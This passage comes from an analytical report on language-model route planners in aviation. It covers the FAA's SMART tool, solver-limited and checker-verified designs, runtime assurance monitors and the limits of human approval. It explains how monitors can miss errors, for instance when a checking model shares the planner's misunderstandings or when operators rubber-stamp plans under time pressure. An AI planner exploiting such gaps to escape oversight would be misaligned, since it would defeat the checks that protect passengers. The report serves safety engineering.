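The answer would help determine which errors to look for. The Democrats worry that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". A language model might do this by describing a runway closure that doesn't exist, which a reviewer could catch by checking official notices. A forecasting model might predict a gap in a storm that never opens. No document would reveal that mistake in advance, so the FAA would have to compare many past forecasts with the weather that followed.

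### National expansion and the ground stop

SMART went into limited use on 21 September at the three main Washington-area airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation before expanding the tool nationwide, but it expanded SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, after 50 days.

Communications became unstable at 17 of these centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

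The failure came three days after the expansion, which raised suspicion. On the first evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no indication of a link to SMART. But he also said officials couldn't rule anything out yet, according to Carr's *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?*. The next day, the heads of the Transportation Department and the FAA said SMART had played no part. ASI also denied that SMART, any of its other products or its connection to the FAA's systems had caused the stop.

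Later findings support these denials. On 30 November, the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, reported that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The network had then flooded with messages. The next day, Bedford gave Congress more detail, according to TPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician had failed to install new equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and forced the change through, unaware of a fault in the main fibre line. This set off a cascade of signals on the backup copper line.

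L3Harris emphasises the equipment, while Bedford emphasises the technician, and both have an interest in who or what is blamed. But neither account involves SMART, and the trouble in El Dorado began almost three weeks before SMART's national expansion. There is little reason to connect SMART to the trouble unless an independent investigation finds otherwise.

The FAA could respond to the outage simply, by stopping departures and letting the flights already in the air land. An air taxi that relied on a planner on the ground would need its fallback plan on board in case of a similar failure.

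### Ten minutes and 80 gallons per flight

The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its initial test, saving an average of ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel on each. That comes to 30 hours and 14,400 gallons in total. If the count covers all 50 days before the expansion, SMART helped reroute an average of fewer than four flights a day.

AP reports these figures without saying how they were measured, and they depend heavily on what the rerouted flights are compared with. Suppose a flight planned to take 150 minutes takes 140 on the recommended route. That is ten minutes less than planned, but if a controller would have offered the crew a shortcut that saved six minutes anyway, SMART contributed only four. An average over rerouted flights also leaves out any delay the new routes caused to other aircraft.

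The area covered is unclear too. The FAA's best example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that became 42 minutes shorter, but the test was supposed to be in the Washington area, far from both cities. The FAA may have tried SMART on routes elsewhere before the official expansion, or its count may include some other kind of trial.

Bedford told Congress that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around a storm that forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. The storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture indicated. The FAA could check his claim by giving SMART only the data available that morning and seeing whether it predicts the storm's speed. To measure SMART's general effect on delays, the FAA could withhold its recommendations on randomly chosen days and compare delays on those days with delays on other days, counting all flights, including those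 SMART didn't reroute.

### The FAA, the controllers and the House Democrats

Traffic managers often have to gather weather, capacity and schedule data from many screens and spreadsheets, so they may notice conflicts only when flights are at the gate or in the air. SMART supplements these tools, and ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, compares it to a chess aid that helps a traffic manager see four or five moves ahead. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, he insists that the human operator makes every decision.

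Airline executives have publicly praised the project. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said it could significantly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather. Some in the industry seem to have been less enthusiastic in private. Airline officials told Politico in September that the tool was not ready to transform flight operations immediately, according to a letter from House Democrats published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026).

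The controllers' union has neither endorsed nor condemned SMART. It said at the launch that it couldn't judge the tool's effect on controllers because it had not taken part in its design, testing or introduction, according to TPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a retired controller, called SMART a step in the right direction but doubted it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

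House Democrats have written three letters about SMART. On 9 October, more than two dozen asked the FAA to pause it until the agency answered their questions about testing, training and oversight. They particularly objected to holding the first trial in Washington, because 67 people had died there in a mid-air collision in January 2025. On 13 October, 23 members asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. They wrote that frontline staff had apparently had little or no input and only limited training. On 24 November, 24 members asked what evidence justified the national expansion and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers.

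Some of their questions now have at least a partial answer.

| Question from House Democrats | What the FAA has said |
|---|---|
| Why expand SMART before the 90 days were over? | Airlines and others wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region |
| Which results would show that it is ready? | Bedford named no benchmarks when a member of the subcommittee asked him, but said a safety officer is part of the project |
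| Can people reject a recommendation? | Yes, FAA staff review each one and local leaders can refuse scheduling suggestions |
| What happens if SMART fails? | It works alongside existing systems, and controllers' own systems don't depend on it |

The FAA has a good argument that SMART poses little immediate danger. If it recommends a poor route three hours before departure, several people would have time to notice, and controllers would still keep the aircraft apart. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, is not satisfied with the assurance that controllers' procedures remain unchanged, and said aviation labour groups were telling him the opposite.

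The Democrats have the stronger case on evaluation. Without published benchmarks, there is no public standard for judging whether the trial failed, and expanding it after 50 days made it harder to compare regions with SMART to regions without it. The Democrats oppose the administration that launched the tool, but an audit would be useful whatever their motives. Larsen is in line to chair the committee in the new Congress, so the questions will probably continue.

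### Software for airline dispatchers

ASI had already built a similar tool, Flyways AI, for airline dispatchers. Buckendorf presents SMART as commercially proven technology because Alaska Airlines and other carriers use Flyways AI, but the two tools have different tasks.

An airline dispatcher looks for a good route for the airline's own flights. Several airlines may choose the same gap in a storm, just as the six air taxis diverted to the same two pads, so someone has to compare all their flights. Bedford says no FAA facility currently has a unified view of the whole national airspace, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Success at one airline is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the software can balance the interests of many airlines.

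Like SMART, Flyways AI may or may not contain a language model. The airline recovery systems described earlier, such as the one at Swiss, show that useful software for disruptions can use solvers instead.

### ChatATC and the records of past delays

One definite example of a language model in this field is the research prototype described in *ChatATC* (Abdulhak, Govindjee and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, one of whom works for the FAA, tried a model on records of ground delay programmes, in which traffic managers hold flights at their departure airports. They collected 86,842 notices that started, changed or cancelled such programmes at 146 airports between 2000 and 2023.

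A traffic manager who expects fog in San Francisco might want to know what colleagues did on similar mornings. The researchers trained one version of the model on 500 notices for San Francisco. It could find programmes by date, cause or permitted arrival rate, but it made errors when they asked for an extreme case, such as the programme with the longest maximum delay.

The researchers point out that traffic managers are less likely to ask such questions. Still, a manager who received a wrong answer could not easily recognise it, since finding the true maximum means comparing every record. An ordinary database can find the largest delay exactly, so it would make sense for the language model to turn the question into a database query and leave the answer to the database, just as a planner can leave the route to a solver. Abdulhak and colleagues checked answers by hand but give no error rate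 for this part.

The researchers also had ChatATC separate two simulated aircraft on a collision course. It succeeded in 30 of 50 runs by changing headings, in 33 of 50 by changing speeds, and in all 50 by changing altitudes. They suspect that altitude was easiest because checking vertical separation requires only subtraction. All the runs began with the same two aircraft in the same positions, so the results cover only one situation.

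Abdulhak and colleagues conclude that the model should have only non-safety-critical roles in traffic management, because it can invent information and nobody has a clear way to verify its output. They leave the final decision to a person and call for tests with more traffic managers. Looking up old notices is a good first task for such a model because no aircraft is waiting for the answer, and a manager who doubts it can open the original notice.

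### The errors that people remove

With SMART, too, people review the software's recommendations before they reach a flight, so its record is a poor guide to autonomous replanning. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of recommendations are bad and reviewers catch 90% of the bad ones. The observed error rate would then be 0.5%, but the same software acting alone would have a rate of 5%. If reviewers trusted the software too much, a known problem with automated advice, they would catch fewer errors and the gap would be smaller.

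Rejecting advice is also fairly safe for an airliner on the ground, because it can leave on its old route or wait. An air taxi whose destination has just closed can't use its old route and needs a new one quickly. The FAA planned to start SMART in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Flying's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Air taxis and delivery drones will fly far lower than that.

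SMART could still produce useful evidence if the FAA recorded every recommendation, whether people accepted it and, if not, why. The letter of 9 October asks whether such records exist. Researchers could then simulate the rejected recommendations and estimate how many would have caused trouble if no one had reviewed them.

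## What automatic limits can be put around the planner?

A new plan for an air taxi, unlike a recommendation from SMART, may have to take effect before anyone can review it, so software has to limit what a language model's plan can do. The tightest limit only lets the model choose among options that a solver has already found safe. A looser one lets the model write the plan, which an independent program then accepts or rejects. The loosest lets the plan take effect while a simple monitor checks the flight and can switch to a fallback plan. Military aircraft already carry such monitors, though not to supervise language models. Most tests of limits on language models have taken place in simulation.

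### Choosing from a solver's list

*ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface (Version 1.0.0)* (Berro, Stefani and Christensen, 2026) is a prototype for simulated air traffic control, built at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A controller describes in ordinary words how to resolve a conflict between two aircraft. According to DLR-KI's documentation, the program generates possible solutions, filters and sorts them by rules, and schedules the commands of the best one. The language model helps determine which solution comes closest to the controller's instructions. Sharifi and colleagues say that designs of this type preserve safety guarantees because the model's output can only filter or rank the solver's candidates.

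If $S$ is the set of options that the solver found safe and $u(x)$ is the model's estimate of how well option $x$ suits the request, the system chooses

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in S} u(x).$$

A bad estimate can send a passenger on a tiresome detour, but it can't produce a route outside $S$. If the model's reply doesn't match any option on the list, the software can use the one the solver ranked first.

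The list can go out of date, though, as it did when the River vertiport dropped out of reach after 30 seconds in the earlier example. The software should therefore recheck the chosen option just before the aircraft turns, which is quick for a single route.

The model can also choose only from the options the solver generates. If the solver returns the five shortest routes, all five may pass the same side of a storm and be too bumpy for a passenger who asked for smooth air. *VLM-MPPI* (2026) uses options designed to differ. A model that reads images and text picks one of six flight modes to match a request such as "fly higher to avoid obstacles", and an optimiser computes the path. In 30 flights through an apartment layout, every mode kept a positive safety margin, measured as the fifth percentile of the clearance. This measure leaves out the closest 5% of the measurements, which matter most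 for collisions.

### The Arlington drone with its controller switched off

A fixed list of manoeuvres gives less protection than one checked for the current situation. In drone work at the University of Texas at Arlington in 2026, a language model picked one manoeuvre at a time from a small, verified library. Even a verified manoeuvre, such as "move forward three metres", can lead into a wall, so a separate controller steered the drone around obstacles using model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller computes the best path for a short time ahead, flies the first part, and then computes again.

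The tests used several language models, from GPT-5.2 to a Qwen model with three billion parameters, and a simulated quadcopter with a depth camera. In one test with the controller off, the language model still reported the obstacle correctly. The drone hit it anyway, because no program used that report to plan a path around the obstacle and the drone flew straight towards the commanded point.

However, the controller received its obstacle positions from the language model, so it was not an independent safeguard. If the model overlooked an obstacle, the controller wouldn't know to avoid it. The controller also treated avoidance as a soft constraint, penalising paths close to an obstacle but not forbidding them. An air taxi should send sensor data straight to the controller, so that a mistake by the model can't hide an obstacle from it.

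The landing tests in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) suggest how much harm bad input can do. A landing counted as successful if the drone touched down within half a metre of the target and stayed out of a one-metre buffer around people. The researchers ran 50 trials in each setting.

| Set-up | Open field | Urban | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 34% | 28% | 32% |
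| Controller with an unaided language model | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Controller with a language model, retrieval and a fixed output format | 96% | 74% | 80% |

The researchers attribute the unaided model's poor results to invented or malformed outputs, which destabilised the planner. A sound controller therefore did worse with the unaided model than without it. The researchers added retrieval and the fixed format together, so it's unclear which helped more. A landing counted as failed may only have missed its target, so these figures aren't collision rates.

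A controller can fail on a bad route even when its obstacle data is correct. *LLM-Land* (2025) notes that model predictive control plans only a short way ahead and assumes that the path it follows is safe. If that path crosses an unsafe area, the controller may break a safety constraint or become unstable. For example, a controller that plans ten seconds ahead at 240 km/h covers only about 670 metres, so it won't react to a dead end two kilometres away. The path search in *LLM-Land* penalises unsafe areas, which makes the controller less likely to receive a path that crosses one.

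### Checking a plan that the model wrote

FRAMe's geometric check compares a finished route with a map. Other checkers also consider how the aircraft moves. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-LLM*, use a control barrier function to check a language model's actions for a drone. In a simple version, $h_k$ is the distance to closed airspace at step $k$, and each action must satisfy

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k.$$

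With $\gamma = 0.1$ and steps of one second, an air taxi may cover at most a tenth of its remaining distance to the boundary each second. At 240 km/h it covers 67 metres a second, so it may fly straight at the boundary until it is about 670 metres away and must then slow down or turn. If every step obeys the rule, the aircraft never crosses the boundary.

Zhao and colleagues used a more elaborate "fuzzy" version and tested it in pursuit scenarios with unknown obstacles and sudden threats. They report much better safety with no loss of performance, and describe the certification as provable. Such a proof assumes that the drone moves as the equations predict and that the obstacle positions are correct.

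A checker can also simulate the plan. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a program that uses no language model. It simulates every possible instruction before using it and allows for uncertainty about aircraft speeds. The same method could test a language model's instructions. Suppose one air taxi follows another 3 km behind for ten minutes, both with a planned speed of 240 km/h. At that speed the gap stays the same. But if the first flies 5% slower than planned and the second 5% faster, each ends up 2 km from its predicted position, which is enough for the second to catch up.

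### How Cognition Envelopes work

A plan can avoid every hazard and still fail its purpose, as when the hospital drone visited one clinic instead of three. In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) propose a check for such errors called a Cognition Envelope. It tests whether a decision makes sense given the evidence and is worth the resources it uses, while an ordinary safety envelope limits where and how an aircraft flies.

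In the paper's example, a drone searching for a missing person spots a possible clue, such as a broken pair of glasses. GPT-4o describes the clue, judges whether it is relevant, proposes areas to search, and decides whether to assign the task to a drone or ask a person. The envelope then checks the proposed search.

| Part of the envelope | In the search |
|---|---|
| $d$, the proposed decision | Search a certain stretch of trail, forest or shoreline next |
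| $e$, the evidence | Where and when someone last saw the person, the person's profile, and the terrain |
| $M$, a separate model that evaluates the decision | A probability map and a calculation of the search's cost in time and battery power |
| $s$, the result of the evaluation | The area's rank, its score compared with the best area, and the map's uncertainty |
| $G$, the rule for what happens next | Accept, alert an operator or reject |

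The map divides the region into cells. The probability of finding the person in cell $c$ depends on

$$R(c) \times A(c),$$

where $R$ is high if the person could have walked there in the time available, given slopes and rivers, and $A$ is high near features that attract lost people, such as roads and shorelines. The software adds up the cells in each area and adjusts for its size.

The envelope accepts a proposed area if it ranks high and its score is reasonably close to the best one. Suppose the best of 20 areas scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.03. The second ranks above 18 others, but its score is only a twentieth of the best, so sending a drone there would probably be a mistake. If an area fails either test but passes at least one of two easier ones, the envelope sends it to an operator. It rejects the rest. The drone continues its current task while the operator reviews the request,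 which is sensible in a search but not for an air taxi heading for a closed vertiport.

The thresholds become easier to pass when the map is uncertain. This sends more borderline plans to operators, as intended, but under the published formula it also lets more plans through without review. That encourages exploration in a search, but greater uncertainty should probably make automatic approval harder for an air taxi.

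### Approvals and rejections in the search tests

The researchers wrote ten search scenarios, half based on historical missions, in five real regions, and varied the clue, the weather and the time since the last sighting. The table shows how the envelope handled the plans when the map didn't yet include the new clue.

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to an operator | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
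| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Farther away | 26% | 30% | 44% |

When the software updated the map with the clue first, it accepted more plans in both groups.

These figures show that the envelope responds to distance, time and terrain, but the researchers don't count how many bad plans it stopped or how many good ones it blocked. Some of the 44% may have been good plans, because a remote clue can be genuine if, for example, someone gave the missing person a lift.

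The update also makes the envelope less independent of the language model. The software adds a clue to the map if the model rates it at least moderately relevant. If the model mistook a stranger's glove for the missing child's, the map would shift towards the glove, and the envelope would be more likely to approve a search there. This didn't happen in the tests, because the model rejected all ten irrelevant clues. It also missed three of 50 relevant ones, in one case because a bird blocked the view. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn that the checker and the language model may rely on overlapping evidence.

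The language model took about 12 seconds per clue, and the map took three seconds for a region of about one square kilometre and a minute for one of 66 square kilometres. An air taxi with 30 seconds to turn back would need much of this work done before take-off. The tests used prepared scenarios instead of full missions. The researchers have not yet tried the whole system on real drones or compared it with a language model that reviews its own decisions.

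For the hospital drone, an envelope could compare the planned stops with the hospital's list of samples to collect. This would show that two clinics were missing, provided the list came from the hospital's records and not from the language model's reading of the request.

### Runtime assurance with a monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance protects a flight after the plan has taken effect. A simple, verified monitor watches a complex component and switches to a safe behaviour before the aircraft breaks a limit. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) covers the method in its standard F3269, with worked examples that include a machine-learning autopilot. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the parts:

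- An input manager checks the incoming data for errors and contradictions.
- A safety monitor watches the complex component, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- A recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, for instance by flying a fallback plan.
- A switch transfers control to the recovery function when the monitor detects trouble.

The air taxi from the earlier example can show how this works. It flies on towards its closed destination while the language model looks for a better option than the Hill vertiport. (River is left out here.) Each second, the monitor predicts how much charge would remain after landing at Hill:

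$$\hat{b} = b - 3 \times \frac{d}{4} - 5,$$

where $b$ is the current charge in per cent and $d$ is the distance to Hill in kilometres. As before, the air taxi covers 4 km a minute, flying uses 3% a minute and landing uses 5%. The aircraft must land with 25%, so the switching rule is to take over when $\hat{b}$ falls to 26%. The extra 1% covers 20 seconds of flight, to allow for the switch and a wide turn. The fallback plan is an approved route to a reserved pad at Hill.

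| Time | Charge | Distance to Hill | Predicted charge after landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45.0% | 10.0 km | 32.5% |
| 60 s | 42.0% | 8.2 km | 30.8% |
| 120 s | 39.0% | 8.2 km | 27.8% |
| 147 s | 37.6% | 8.9 km | 26.0%: switch to the fallback plan |
| 161 s | 37.0% | 9.3 km | 25.0%: last moment to turn |

The monitor needs the battery charge, the position, the wind (which this example leaves out) and the state of the pad at Hill, but it doesn't have to interpret the language model's plan. After the switch, a gust may push the prediction back above 26%, and control could pass back and forth. The simplest remedy is to keep the planner disconnected until the aircraft has landed.

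Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a rule that every situation the complex component may get into must have a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or rule out operation in that situation. For an air taxi, this means rejecting any new route that passes through a point with no reachable fallback, even if the route otherwise looks fine.

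One well-known automatic limit is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which military aircraft use. It warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond (Brat and Pai, 2023, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*). Unlike the monitor in the example, it doesn't need a free landing pad, because an aircraft can usually pull up wherever it is.

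*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study for NASA and the FAA, applies the method to flight and propulsion control on a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off vertically, similar to an air taxi. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of small drones with software that worked independently of the autopilot, assessed risks in real time and could start an emergency procedure automatically or through a pilot. Both projects involved supervising aircraft control, which has much clearer limits than a language model's choice of destination.

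An aircraft may also need several monitors, and their responses can conflict. If a battery monitor triggers an immediate landing and the only clear field is outside the geofence, someone must have decided beforehand which limit to break. An earlier NASA project combined ground-collision avoidance, a geofence and a forced-landing system on small drones. It included rules for when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the vehicle.

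### Errors that can pass every check

All of these limits could have failed to protect against the crane in Tolleson. Without data on the crane, a solver would have listed the route as safe, a checker would have accepted it, and a battery monitor would not have intervened.

Incorrect data is easier to catch when there is other data to compare it with. Brat and Pai give the example of satellite navigation, where a receiver can use extra signals to detect a faulty one. But an operator may have only one forecast of the gusts at a vertiport. The input manager can then check whether the forecast is recent and its numbers plausible, but a forecast that passes both checks can still be wrong.

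A second language model may seem an easy way to get an independent check. Suppose 4% of a planner's routes are bad and the second model misses a fifth of the bad ones. If its errors are independent of the planner's, 0.8% of all routes are bad and accepted. But suppose half of the bad routes come from a misunderstanding that both models share, so that the second always accepts them. The share then rises to

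$$2\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 2.4\%,$$

three times as high. (The percentages are invented.) Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but many models learn from similar text, and an ambiguous request stays ambiguous for all of them. Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor be as independent as possible of the system it watches and that the same conditions shouldn't disable both.

They also recommend verifying that the backup is safe from any state in which the monitor might switch to it. That is hard when the backup depends on other people, because another aircraft in an emergency may take the reserved pad at Hill while the air taxi is still flying away. The monitor should therefore switch as soon as a fallback is at risk of becoming unavailable, as well as when the battery runs low. A very cautious operator would turn towards Hill after 30 seconds, when River goes out of reach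 and Hill is the only alternate left. The language model would then have almost two minutes less to plan with the aircraft still on its original course.

### How much freedom is worth keeping

| Limit | What the model can still contribute | What the operator gains | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a solver's list | Preferences that the solver doesn't represent | Every option meets the stated constraints | Good options the solver didn't generate |
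| Independent checker | New routes and unusual solutions | Every accepted plan passes the stated checks | Good plans the checker rejects, and time for new attempts |
| Runtime assurance | Any plan, until the monitor intervenes | The aircraft stays within the monitored limits, if the fallback works | Plans abandoned halfway, and situations without a fallback |

The tightest limit probably has little downside for an air taxi in flight. The air taxi in the example could reach only two vertiports, and a solver can list both in a fraction of a second. A language model could still help choose between them, for instance if a passenger needs a lift at the vertiport. Before take-off there is more time and there are many more options, such as another departure time, another vertiport or a car. The freedom to write a new plan is therefore more useful, and a checker has time to reject a few attempts.

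Runtime assurance should supplement the other limits during the flight. Brat and Pai stress that it doesn't remove the obligation to show that the supervised system is good enough. Frequent switches to fallback plans would also fill the landing pads that other flights might need.

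## Can people and regulators oversee a language model's replanning?

A person can usefully check a language model's new plan if they have enough time, some information that didn't come from the planner, and a safe alternative in case they reject the plan. In flight, at least one of these is often missing, so people probably make their most useful decisions before take-off. Regulators have begun to write requirements for AI in aviation, but at the end of 2026 the texts that matter most for language models are still proposals and guidance. The evidence comes from simulator experiments and official documents, not from flights that a language model has replanned in service.

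### Approval, override and limits set in advance

A new plan takes effect only when the operator accepts it if the operator has to approve each plan, but takes effect unless the operator stops it if the operator can only override. With limits set in advance, the operator decides before the flight which landing sites, routes and battery reserves the planner may use, and software applies those decisions later.

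Suppose a vertiport closes while the operator is on the phone for 40 seconds. If the operator must approve each new plan, the air taxi loses any options that expire during the wait. If the model can act unless the operator overrides it, the air taxi has already turned, perhaps towards the wrong place. If the operator set limits in advance, it has turned towards an alternate that the operator accepted that morning, when there was time to look at the map. This works only if the operator anticipated this kind of closure and the alternate is still open.

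An operator can combine these arrangements, for instance by approving alternates in advance and new routes one at a time. People often call all of them "human oversight", a term that doesn't show how little a person may decide.

### Experiments with pilots, controllers and operators

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports the experiment closest to replanning. Thirty airline pilots changed flight plans in response to bad weather, using different versions of a planning program. In one version the pilots sketched their own routes, and in another the program also proposed a route automatically. When the program's proposal was poor, pilots who saw it were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had to work out their own. The task was familiar to the pilots, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

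Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured over-reliance among students in a simpler flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed that it was wrong. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found a similar problem among experienced air traffic controllers. A reliable aid helped them detect conflicts, but when the aid was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it.

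One person can also supervise only a limited number of aircraft. For *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and situational awareness were clearly worse with 16. The researchers suggest that performance drops once a supervisor is busy more than about 70% of the time.

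That threshold allows a rough estimate of how many air taxis one supervisor can oversee. If judging a plan takes 30 seconds, a supervisor who is busy 70% of the time can judge 84 plans an hour. That is enough for eight aircraft if a storm means each needs a new plan every six minutes. Both times are assumptions. But if all eight need a plan at once, the last one waits four minutes, and by then the air taxi in the earlier example could no longer have reached either alternate with its reserve.

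More frequent replanning can make oversight harder. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) varied how often software asked an operator to consider a new plan for a group of unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and lowered overall system performance. A language model can easily produce a slightly better plan every minute, so designers should probably not have it present operators with plans that offer only small improvements.

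None of the programs in these experiments contained a language model. A language model can add a fluent explanation to each plan, which might expose a mistake or make a bad plan more convincing. Finding out which happens more often would take an experiment, ideally with professional dispatchers and some deliberately wrong plans.

### When approval becomes a formality

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation rules for the EU, warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" (EASA, 2026). In the same paper, written for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, it suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal situations as well as normal ones.

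A dispatcher's approval is usually a real check when a proposed reroute arrives an hour before departure. The dispatcher can compare the route with a separate forecast, phone the captain, and keep the old plan if the new one looks odd.

An operator who has only ten seconds to approve a new plan usually can't check it properly. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read, before the operator has looked at the map. Approval can also fail as a check when there is plenty of time. If the display shows only the information the planner used, it will omit any closure the planner missed. And if rejecting the plan leaves the aircraft without one, most operators will accept it.

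A short deadline matters less if the question is simple. An operator may not be able to judge a whole diversion in ten seconds but can look at a camera feed and confirm that nobody is standing on a landing pad. Software should check the battery, the airspace and the other traffic, and ask the operator only about what it can't determine.

The share of plans that operators approve is a poor measure of how carefully they read them, because approving everything is correct if every plan is good. An employer could test how carefully operators read by mixing known bad plans into simulator sessions with realistic deadlines. If operators reject 18 of 20 bad plans when they have two minutes but only four when they have fifteen seconds, then fifteen seconds is too short for their approval to be a reliable check. The employer should also count the good plans they reject, since operators who rejected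 everything would catch all 20 bad ones.

### Two AI controllers take a trainee's test

People can also judge a system before it enters service. In the January 2026 study *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, instructors examined two AI controllers much as they would examine human trainees. The researchers work at the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which controls en-route air traffic over the UK.

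New controllers at NATS begin with a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional piece of airspace called Medway. UK law lays down the requirements for this training. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers adapted the practical part for machines. They kept four areas of competence:

- safety
- controlling, which means giving effective and timely instructions
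- planning ahead
- coordination, which means handing aircraft to neighbouring sectors as agreed.

They left out communication and human factors, which also count for human trainees. The AI controllers sent their instructions directly to the simulator instead of speaking to a pilot.

Each AI controller took three thirty-minute exercises, which the researchers had kept separate from the practice exercises, as the college does with its own exams. Instructors watched the runs, graded each competence on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. An assessor then read all the reports and judged each competence satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There was no fixed pass mark, but a candidate had to be satisfactory in every competence to pass.

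Neither candidate was a language model. Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from expert interviews and training material. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm that adjusts the waypoints and altitudes of each aircraft's planned path.

| Attempt | Good enough | Not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four areas |
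| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both therefore failed, Hawk even on its second attempt. Falcon failed on safety although it had no loss of separation in any exercise. One report on Hawk also notes that separation held throughout, but lists an unsafe instruction and six failures to *ensure* separation.

Controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude will pass six nautical miles apart if both fly exactly as predicted. Separation will probably hold, but a stronger wind or a slow response from a pilot could bring them within the five-mile minimum. A good trainee would put them at different altitudes until they have passed. A success rate based only on losses of separation doesn't distinguish between this solution and leaving them at the same altitude,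 as long as separation holds. GPT-4o's 119 successes in 120 conflicts in the Delft test were measured this way, so they don't show whether it would have met the standard expected of a trainee controller.

The written reasons also helped the developers. After an instructor remarked that Hawk's plans seemed short-term, the developers changed its rules so that Hawk would identify conflicts earlier. Hawk did better on its second attempt, but that attempt apparently used the same three exercises, so part of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

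To check whether instructors agree with one another, the researchers also had at least seven of them grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by AI controllers. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and grades were about as consistent for the AI controllers as for the trainees. That is enough agreement for the grades to be useful, though a single instructor's grade for one run could still differ from what most instructors would give.

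A language model could take the same test, because the framework accepts any program that can send instructions to the simulator. But three runs would be too few. Even if a model passed all three, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 63%, since a model that fails that often still has a 5% chance of three successes in a row. Examiners know from experience what a human trainee who handles three exercises can probably do in other situations, but they have no such experience with a language model, which may answer differently when someone rewords a message. The model should therefore repeat each exercise many times, with small changes. Communication would have to return to the exam, since handling words is the main reason to use such a model.

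Keeping test exercises secret also matters more for a language model, because published exercises may end up in the text that future models learn from. The researchers plan to release an open set so that others can use the framework. This will help developers, but examiners would still need a hidden set.

An exam for trip replanning would have to be closer to a dispatcher's work. Examiners could check whether the planner always keeps a fallback available and how often it uses the battery reserve to its limit.

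### EASA's four levels of AI

EASA classifies AI in aviation by the relationship between the system and its user. NeLV's levels are instead based on how many components the language model replaces.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | A planner at this level might |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, without a link to a decision | Sort airspace notices in the background |
| 1 | Supports a person, who decides | Propose three reroutes to a dispatcher |
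| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Divert an air taxi while an operator can overrule it |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Replan for a whole fleet and alert someone only in trouble |

The same software can move between levels. A Level 1 planner becomes a Level 2 planner, with the same language model, if an operator no longer has to press "accept".

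In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI, which includes language models, for later. EASA also intends to amend existing law, including the rules on air taxis, controllers' licences, airports and U-space (Europe's automated traffic services for drones).

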